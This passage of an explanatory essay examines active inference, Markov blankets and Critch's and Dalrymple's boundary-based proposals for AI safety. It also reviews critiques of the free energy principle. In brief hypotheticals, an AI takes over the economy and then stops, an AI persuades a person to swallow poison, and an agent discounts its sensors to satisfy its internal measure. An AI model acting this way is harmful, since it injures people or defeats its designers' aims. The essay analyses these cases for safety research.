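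In another experiment by Dutta and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote product descriptions for users who had not said what style they wanted. A separate rule determined whether to ask about tone, length or format first, weighing the uncertainty about each against the tokens a question would use. On 24 new tasks, nine descriptions (37.5%) passed an automatic check with this rule, compared with one (4.2%) without any questions. But the check covered only length and format, not tone, and Dutta and colleagues had given length and format more weight in the rule, so they had supplied the knowledge of what was worth asking.

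Other researchers have studied the same ability using information gain without active inference. In 858 guessing games, *GuessingGame* (2025) found that when a model's questions were one standard deviation more informative, the expected game length fell by 43%. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) had models play a version of Battleship in which players can ask about the hidden ships. According to MIT EECS's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"*, a better method of choosing questions and moves raised the small model Llama 4 Scout's win rate against people from 8% to 82%. Scout then did better than GPT-5 at about 1% of the cost. In *CA-BED*, Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) plan a model's questions several turns ahead with Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory that information gain comes from.

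*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) does use the full expected free energy, to choose a chatbot's next action based on what it might learn about the user and which reactions its designers prefer. The researchers added this planner to the language model, so good results would support the planner's design, as with AXIOM, but could not show that language models are active inference agents by themselves.

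### Measuring agency

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using the theory to measure how much agency an AI system has, whether or not its designers had active inference in mind. Friston is again a co-author. They define an agent's actions as intentional (based on its beliefs and desires), rational (following from its model of the world) and explainable (traceable to its internal states). Their measure is empowerment, the most information that the choice of an action can carry about the observation the agent expects next. Empowerment is zero if the actions make no difference to that observation, and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits if three actions lead with certainty to three different observations.

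They demonstrate the idea on an agent in a simplified T-maze, and obtain zero, intermediate and high agency by changing its generative model. The agent's beliefs and preferences are tables of numbers that its designers wrote, so anyone can look them up. A language model has no such tables, so a researcher would have to infer its beliefs and preferences from its behaviour. Wilson and colleagues hold that an active inference agent is always rational given its generative model, and that odd behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions. A researcher who chooses the generative model after seeing the behaviour could therefore fit almost any behaviour, as with the steam-engine governor.

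Isomura and colleagues partly avoided this problem with their neurons by fitting a model to early sessions and using it to predict later ones. One could do the same with a language model agent, using a task where active inference and its rivals disagree. They largely agree in the question game, because every informative answer helps to find the item, but they disagree in the maze with the irrelevant notice. In a similar test, an agent could choose between a yes-or-no question about a fact relevant to its task and a question with hundreds of possible answers about an irrelevant fact. If its generative model includes both facts and its preferences are weak enough, an agent that minimises expected free energy will prefer the irrelevant question, while one that plans only for reward will never give up reward to ask it. The researcher would have to fix the generative model and the strength of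 the preferences before seeing the agent's choices. Otherwise, if the agent ignored the irrelevant question, the researcher could fit that choice by leaving the irrelevant fact out of the model.

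## Markov blankets in proposals for AI safety

Some AI safety researchers propose drawing a Markov blanket around each person and forbidding AI systems to cross it. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Andrew Critch defines the boundary of a living system, such as a cell, a person or a country, as an approximate Markov blanket with separate channels for incoming and outgoing influence. Critch expects people and machines to agree about boundaries more easily than about preferences, because defining a boundary requires only mutual information and causation.

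### Leakage in both directions

Critch uses the same four-way split as Friston under different names. The "viscera" are the internal states λ, and the "environment" is the external states ψ. The "passive boundary" is the part that the environment mostly controls, such as the retina, and corresponds to the sensory states s. The "active boundary" is the part that the viscera mostly control, such as the hands, and corresponds to the active states a. Time advances in steps, and two quantities measure how far the boundary leaks:

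$$\text{infiltration} = \mathrm{Agg}_t\; I\big(\lambda_{t+1}, a_{t+1};\, \psi_t \mid \lambda_t, a_t, s_t\big),$$

$$\text{exfiltration} = \mathrm{Agg}_t\; I\big(s_{t+1}, \psi_{t+1};\, \lambda_t \mid a_t, s_t, \psi_t\big).$$

Here I is mutual information, and Agg combines the steps, for instance by average or maximum. Infiltration is how much knowing the state of the outside world would help an observer predict what a person thinks and does next, if the observer already knew the state of the person's mind, body and senses. Exfiltration, such as mind-reading, is the reverse. The boundary is perfect if both are zero.

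These measures avoid one problem with blankets defined at a single instant. In the three-variable example, the blanket failed because the recorder stored old sensor readings. But over a short step, the recorder's next value depends only on its own present value and the sensor's, so infiltration is zero. An animal can therefore have a memory without breaching its boundary.

Suppose a man has tea or coffee each morning, and even someone who knew everything about his mind and senses could only guess which. If a friend asks him to have tea, the request reaches him through his ears, so it is part of the sensory state and infiltration stays at zero. If a hidden device acts directly on his brain and makes the choice at random, infiltration is 1 bit per morning. If the device does this on only one morning in five, infiltration is 0.2 bits. Suppose instead that the device doesn't affect his choice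 of drink but has a one in a thousand chance of stopping his heart. Infiltration is then only 0.011 bits, because the event is rare.

The measure therefore counts how much influence gets in, regardless of the damage it does. *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* distinguishes violating a boundary, as an injection of harmless saline does, from destroying it, as an injection of poison does.

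Whether an event counts as infiltration also depends on the length of a time step. If a step lasts a day, a shooting counts as infiltration. But the bullet has to pass through the skin, so if a step lasts a microsecond and the boundary state describes everything at the skin, that state already includes the bullet on its way in, and infiltration is zero.

Critch adds a condition that could deal with this. A living system has to follow a decision rule, which predicts its next internal and active states from its present internal, active and sensory states. The system survives as long as its decisions and its surroundings keep the rule accurate. A rule for healthy people would be wrong about someone who had been shot, so the injury would show up as an error.

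Critch leaves open which rules to allow, and the rule "stay as you are" accurately describes a rock for millions of years. Rocks are a problem for any definition of agents that relies on boundaries, because their boundaries are clearer and last longer than an animal's. A definition could require an agent to exchange a minimum amount of information with its surroundings, but someone would have to choose that minimum. A better reply is that repair is the important property, as the enactive approach holds, because an injured person heals and a smashed rock does not.

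### From boundaries to a safety rule

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, an essay by Chris Lakin, turns the measure into a rule for AI by defining a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. David Dalrymple (davidad) had already included boundaries in a larger plan, the Open Agency Architecture, which *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* dates to December 2022. In this architecture, people and AI systems build a formal model of the world, and the AI's plans must meet safety conditions stated in that model.

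The conditions have to be strong enough to keep people alive and simple enough to write down. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* quotes Dalrymple's hope for a property that lies between everything humanity would endorse on full reflection and "Don't Kill Everyone". *Safety First* gives a more detailed hypothesis, that there is a set of features of possible futures, each with a score of zero or below, such that keeping every score near zero is feasible and makes human survival very likely. Dalrymple was optimistic about finding such features largely because of the work on boundaries. According to *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, he had also proposed a "night watchman" AI that would guarantee everyone a baseline of security and do nothing else.

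Dalrymple's own definition of a violation, which he calls piercing, is based on prediction. One starts with a simplified model of a person in which the outside affects the inside only through the boundary. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse, compared with a model that has the same parts but allows direct influence across the boundary. In a discussion below *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he applied the definition to seven cases from another reader:

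| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not | Ordinary speech reaches people through their senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Separate goals have to secure food and water |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help does not count as an effect |
| Enclosing someone's house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
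| Giving someone food they would have bought | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade to someone influenced by an advert | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency without corrupting it |
| Showing them the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the advert works like ordinary persuasion |

The verdicts on food and concrete are hard to reconcile. Both acts leave the victim's skin intact, and the victim learns of both through the senses. The verdicts differ because Dalrymple's model of a person includes being able to walk down the street but not being able to find a meal. If it included regular meals, destroying the food would presumably spoil its predictions as well, so which of these acts counts as an attack depends on what the model's author chooses to include.

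### Harm without crossing, and crossing without harm

Dalrymple accepts that boundaries are not enough, and would add a short list of positive goals such as clean water, food and breathable air. Some harms would not be covered even with that list. Another reader imagines Bob, who wants to hurt Steve and does so by creating minds that Steve would care about and tormenting them in secret, so that nothing inside Steve's boundary changes. In a comment on the compilation, Roman Leventov, a co-author of *Predictive Minds*, imagines an AI system that runs the whole economy until people can no longer do so, and then stops, which kills everyone without crossing any boundary.

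Some boundary crossings are helpful, as in surgery, and Critch uses an organism's decision rule to account for consent. When two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open up to exchange DNA, material crosses Bailey's boundary but does not violate it if Bailey's own rule led to the opening. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* applies a similar idea to a patient who agrees to have a tumour removed. An AI system that only kept blades away from skin would stop the surgeon. To allow the operation, it would need what Dalrymple calls boundary protocols, an idea he attributes to Critch. Dalrymple does not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

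Viruses are also a problem for the idea that a system consents when its own rule opens the boundary. A reader of the essay on membranes points out that a virus often gets into a cell because the cell takes it in, much as it takes in nutrients. The cell's normal machinery opens the boundary in both cases, so calling only the virus a violation requires considering what is good for the cell, and boundaries were supposed to make that unnecessary.

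Persuasion poses the same problem for people. If an AI system talks someone into swallowing poison, the victim's decision rule may have worked as usual. Dalrymple calls this a weak point of the concept. One remedy he suggests is to stop superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, by having weaker AI systems reject any action that looks like a message. This would also rule out most current uses of AI.

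A system that only guarded boundaries could not cure cancer, because cancer occurs inside the person's Markov blanket. Dalrymple acknowledges this limit but says the approach would still protect people from violence and pandemics.

### Choosing the boundary

Critch's examples of boundaries include fences and national borders, which depend on law and custom. In a comment on the conversation with Dalrymple, Evan Miyazono argues that people will have to choose some boundaries according to their preferences. He asks when a fetus gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia is always a violation, and how much of a toxin one person may give another, since everyone breathes out carbon dioxide near other people and many people serve others alcohol. He sees an advantage in choosing, because an AI system could then follow the boundaries the law already protects.

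Such a choice may be legitimate, but making it means giving up the hope that an AI system could find the right boundaries in the statistics. Abram Demski, who wrote *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, later added that its argument wrongly assumed a blanket has to fit neatly into a causal model. This correction reopens the possibility of blankets that move with an agent, but doesn't provide a way to find them. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, he says he knows of no framework that works, but would like a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary". That definition would have to cover an AI system's intentions as well as its effects.

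Dalrymple went on to lead a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency. The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), gives a different example of a safety condition, which limits the probability that an AI system's actions injure someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. This handles the destroyed food better than piercing does, since starvation is an injury however it is caused. But someone still has to define "injured" and decide what "nothing" means. If it means switching the system off today, Leventov's AI does no harm when it stops running the economy, because stopping is doing nothing, but the same act is a catastrophe if "nothing" means never having taken over the economy.

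The programme has since changed direction. ARIA (2025) gave shorter timelines for AI's effects on society as one reason to concentrate on areas such as cybersecurity, where results come faster. *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the thesis from May 2026 by Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, keeps the comparison with doing nothing as an example of a specification but does not mention Markov blankets. Ammann wants the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable, which treats the choice of what to protect as a political question.

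### Goals as strong predictions

Safety also depends on what AI systems aim at. Active inference treats a goal as a strong prediction. Critch rejects this, though he otherwise finds the theory's picture of organisms close to his own. He objects that many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of minimising anything, and he thinks they persist by keeping themselves working as decision-makers, not by avoiding surprise. He also objects that energy minimisation overlooks deals by which organisms could save energy for other purposes, but here he seems to confuse variational free energy with physical energy.

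A more serious worry for safety is that an agent can make a prediction come true by changing the world or by changing its mind. Some people in AI safety have used this to explain self-deception. For example, a student may think of herself as successful. Admission to a famous university would confirm this, but a rejection would count against it. She can protect her self-image by deciding that the courses there are dull and applying somewhere easier.

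Minimising free energy can favour such behaviour, as an exam illustrates. Suppose the student expects her ability to be worth 70 marks, with a standard deviation of 5, and believes that exams measure ability with an error of 5 marks. She scores 50. Under her model, the surprisal of this result is 6.9 nats, and her best estimate of her ability falls to 60. If she instead decides that exams have an error of about 19 marks, the surprisal falls to 4.4 nats, and her estimate falls only to about 69. Studying harder might lower the surprisal of her next result, but distrusting the exam immediately lowers the surprisal of this one.

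She would find this harder if her model also had to explain her classmates' marks, which would be widely scattered if exams were so unreliable. Other evidence can therefore stop an agent from wrongly dismissing an observation as unreliable. An artificial agent that learns how far to trust its sensors could make the same mistake if it has little other evidence. It would then satisfy its internal measure of success without achieving what its designers wanted. The designers could fix the level of trust in advance, but the agent could not then learn that a sensor had broken.

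### Agents made of agents

The student also seems to be in conflict with herself, since one part of her wants the truth and another wants reassurance. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued for a theory of agency that describes larger agents as coalitions of smaller ones at every scale, from the parts of a mind to people, companies and countries. The usual theory, in which an agent maximises a single utility function, describes a coalition badly, because members with different goals have reason to misrepresent what they want. Ngo regards active inference as another incomplete starting point for such a theory.

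Writers on the free energy principle often say that a group whose members maintain a shared Markov blanket is itself an active inference agent. *As One and Many* (2024), a simulation study published in *Entropy* in 2025, examines how such a group's generative model relates to those of its members. The researchers wrote the members' models but have to infer the group's.

The researchers study the group as psychologists study a person. They give it a task with three slot machines, each with its own probabilities for two possible outcomes, and record what the group observes and which machine it chooses. Then they fit an active inference model to the record as if it came from a single player. The method requires a clear list of the group's observations and actions, a suitable kind of model, and behaviour that can distinguish one set of model parameters from another.

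The study reports that even in this setting, the relationship between the group's model and its members' models is not simple. This can happen when a group votes. If three members each choose the better of two machines 70% of the time, independently, and the group follows the majority, the group chooses the better machine 78.4% of the time. A modeller who treated the group as one player would infer a precision γ (the measure of confidence in the maze example) about one and a half times that of any member, but the increase would come from the voting rule rather than from any member's beliefs.

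The study does not settle when a group becomes an agent, because the researchers arranged the members inside a fixed blanket from the start. Fitting an active inference model to the group's choices does not settle it either, since such a model can fit almost any choices. A stronger test would be whether treating the group as one agent predicts new choices better than modelling the members separately.

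### Wanting and expecting

In the essay *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes argues that the principle is of little use for understanding any agent. He accepts that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, predicts sensory input and learns from its errors, which is a falsifiable claim about one part of the brain. He objects to the principle as a theory of everything the brain does, calling it an unfalsifiable tautology.

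Every mathematical theorem is a tautology, so being one is not a fault in itself. Byrnes compares the free energy principle with Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in the laws of physics to conserved quantities such as angular momentum. A physicist who tried to avoid Noether's theorem would soon have to prove it again while working on something else. But Byrnes has found no claim about how the brain works that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it. He also doubts that a principle that fits bacteria equally well is a good starting point for understanding human creativity or self-reflection.

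He argues that the description can even make a device's behavior harder to work out, and asks what a thermostat would do if its spring were slightly sticky, or if its heater could come on only once an hour. Someone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback loop can answer quickly, while someone who thinks of it as predicting a constant temperature would have to derive new equations first. The steam-engine governor supports this point, since only the mechanics explained why it hunts.

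Byrnes makes a similar complaint about the word "prediction". A weather computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one, but a thermostat does not. If both of them predict, the word no longer refers specifically to the ability to build a model of the future and plan with it. He also argues that perception and action need different algorithms, because the senses show what a failed prediction should have been, but nothing shows which action would have worked in place of a failed one. AXIOM fits this argument, because it updates its model in one way and chooses its actions in another.

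In December 2024 Byrnes added an objection he considers obvious, that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. A job applicant may be sure of rejection and still badly want the job.

A possible answer appears in *I don't get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you for understanding the DishBrain experiment?*, an online discussion of the neurons that played Pong. "Belief" is a technical term for any probability distribution, and a goal is a distribution over future observations. Before the agent in the maze reads the cue, it gives an upper arm a 50% chance of containing food, but its preferences make food about 55 times as probable as an empty arm. Because these distributions are separate, the agent can want food without expecting it.

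The answer to Byrnes's objection works for agents that plan, but it separates their preferences from their expectations. Calling the preferences a prediction then adds nothing beyond calling them a reward, except for the way the formula scores mixtures of outcomes. In simpler models such as the room heater, a single number is both the goal and the expected temperature, so the objection still holds.

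In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov finds none of Byrnes's arguments both valid and strong. He replies to the thermostat example that control theory works well for engineered machines but gives a very incomplete picture of brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. This is a fair limit on the example, though it doesn't show that active inference does any better with such systems. Leventov himself thinks active inference will fail as a general theory of agency, because it cannot yet handle how inference and decisions depend on context. He still expects it to remain useful, as Newton's mechanics has.

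According to a comment on Byrnes's essay, Jeff Beck defends the free energy principle as a way to define agency exactly, much as mathematicians had to formalise set theory after Bertrand Russell found a paradox in the informal version. But a definition of agency is useful only if it excludes some things, and the principle's definitions have included warm stones and room heaters.

Kagan and colleagues used the free energy principle to choose the feedback for cultured neurons playing Pong, so the claim that it yields no useful predictions is slightly too strong. However, a simpler mechanism could explain why the cultures improved.

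### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This definition does not use Markov blankets or free energy. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if someone widened the pipe.

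Kenton and colleagues draw a causal diagram with two kinds of variables. Some represent events, such as a move and its result. Others, called mechanisms, represent the rules that connect the events, such as how a move leads to a result or how the system picks its moves. An experimenter changes how moves lead to results and checks whether the way the system picks its moves changes in response.

One could test a maze-playing program by swapping its controls, so that "left" takes it to the right arm. A program that replays a recorded sequence of moves will end up in the wrong arm. A program that plans or learns will start using the other control, if it can detect the swap. A room heater fails the test, because if someone replaced its heating element with a cooling one, it would keep cooling a cold room.

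The result depends on what the experiment counts as part of the system. A neural network whose weights no longer change may keep pressing the old button, but it would learn the new one if its developers resumed training. In that case, the network meets the definition only in combination with its training process. An agent built on a language model might adapt without further training if it can see the results of its commands. An experimenter could check this by changing what a command does partway through a task.

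Of the definitions compared here, this one is the most useful to check on a real program. Researchers usually know a program's Markov blanket in advance and can nearly always find a free energy description, so neither tells them much. The test with swapped controls could have either result, depending on how the program works. The experimenter still has to choose the variables and the changes, and a program may respond to one change but not another.

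The test identifies systems that adapt their actions to the consequences, but it doesn't determine which of them to protect. A chess program might do better on it than a newborn baby. Lakin nevertheless suggests that an AI system might use this kind of causal discovery to find people's Markov blankets, and reports that a member of the group behind *Discovering Agents* thought it might be possible to find real-world agents that way. If the system couldn't learn enough by watching, it would have to experiment by changing the effects of people's actions, which would interfere with the people it was meant to protect.
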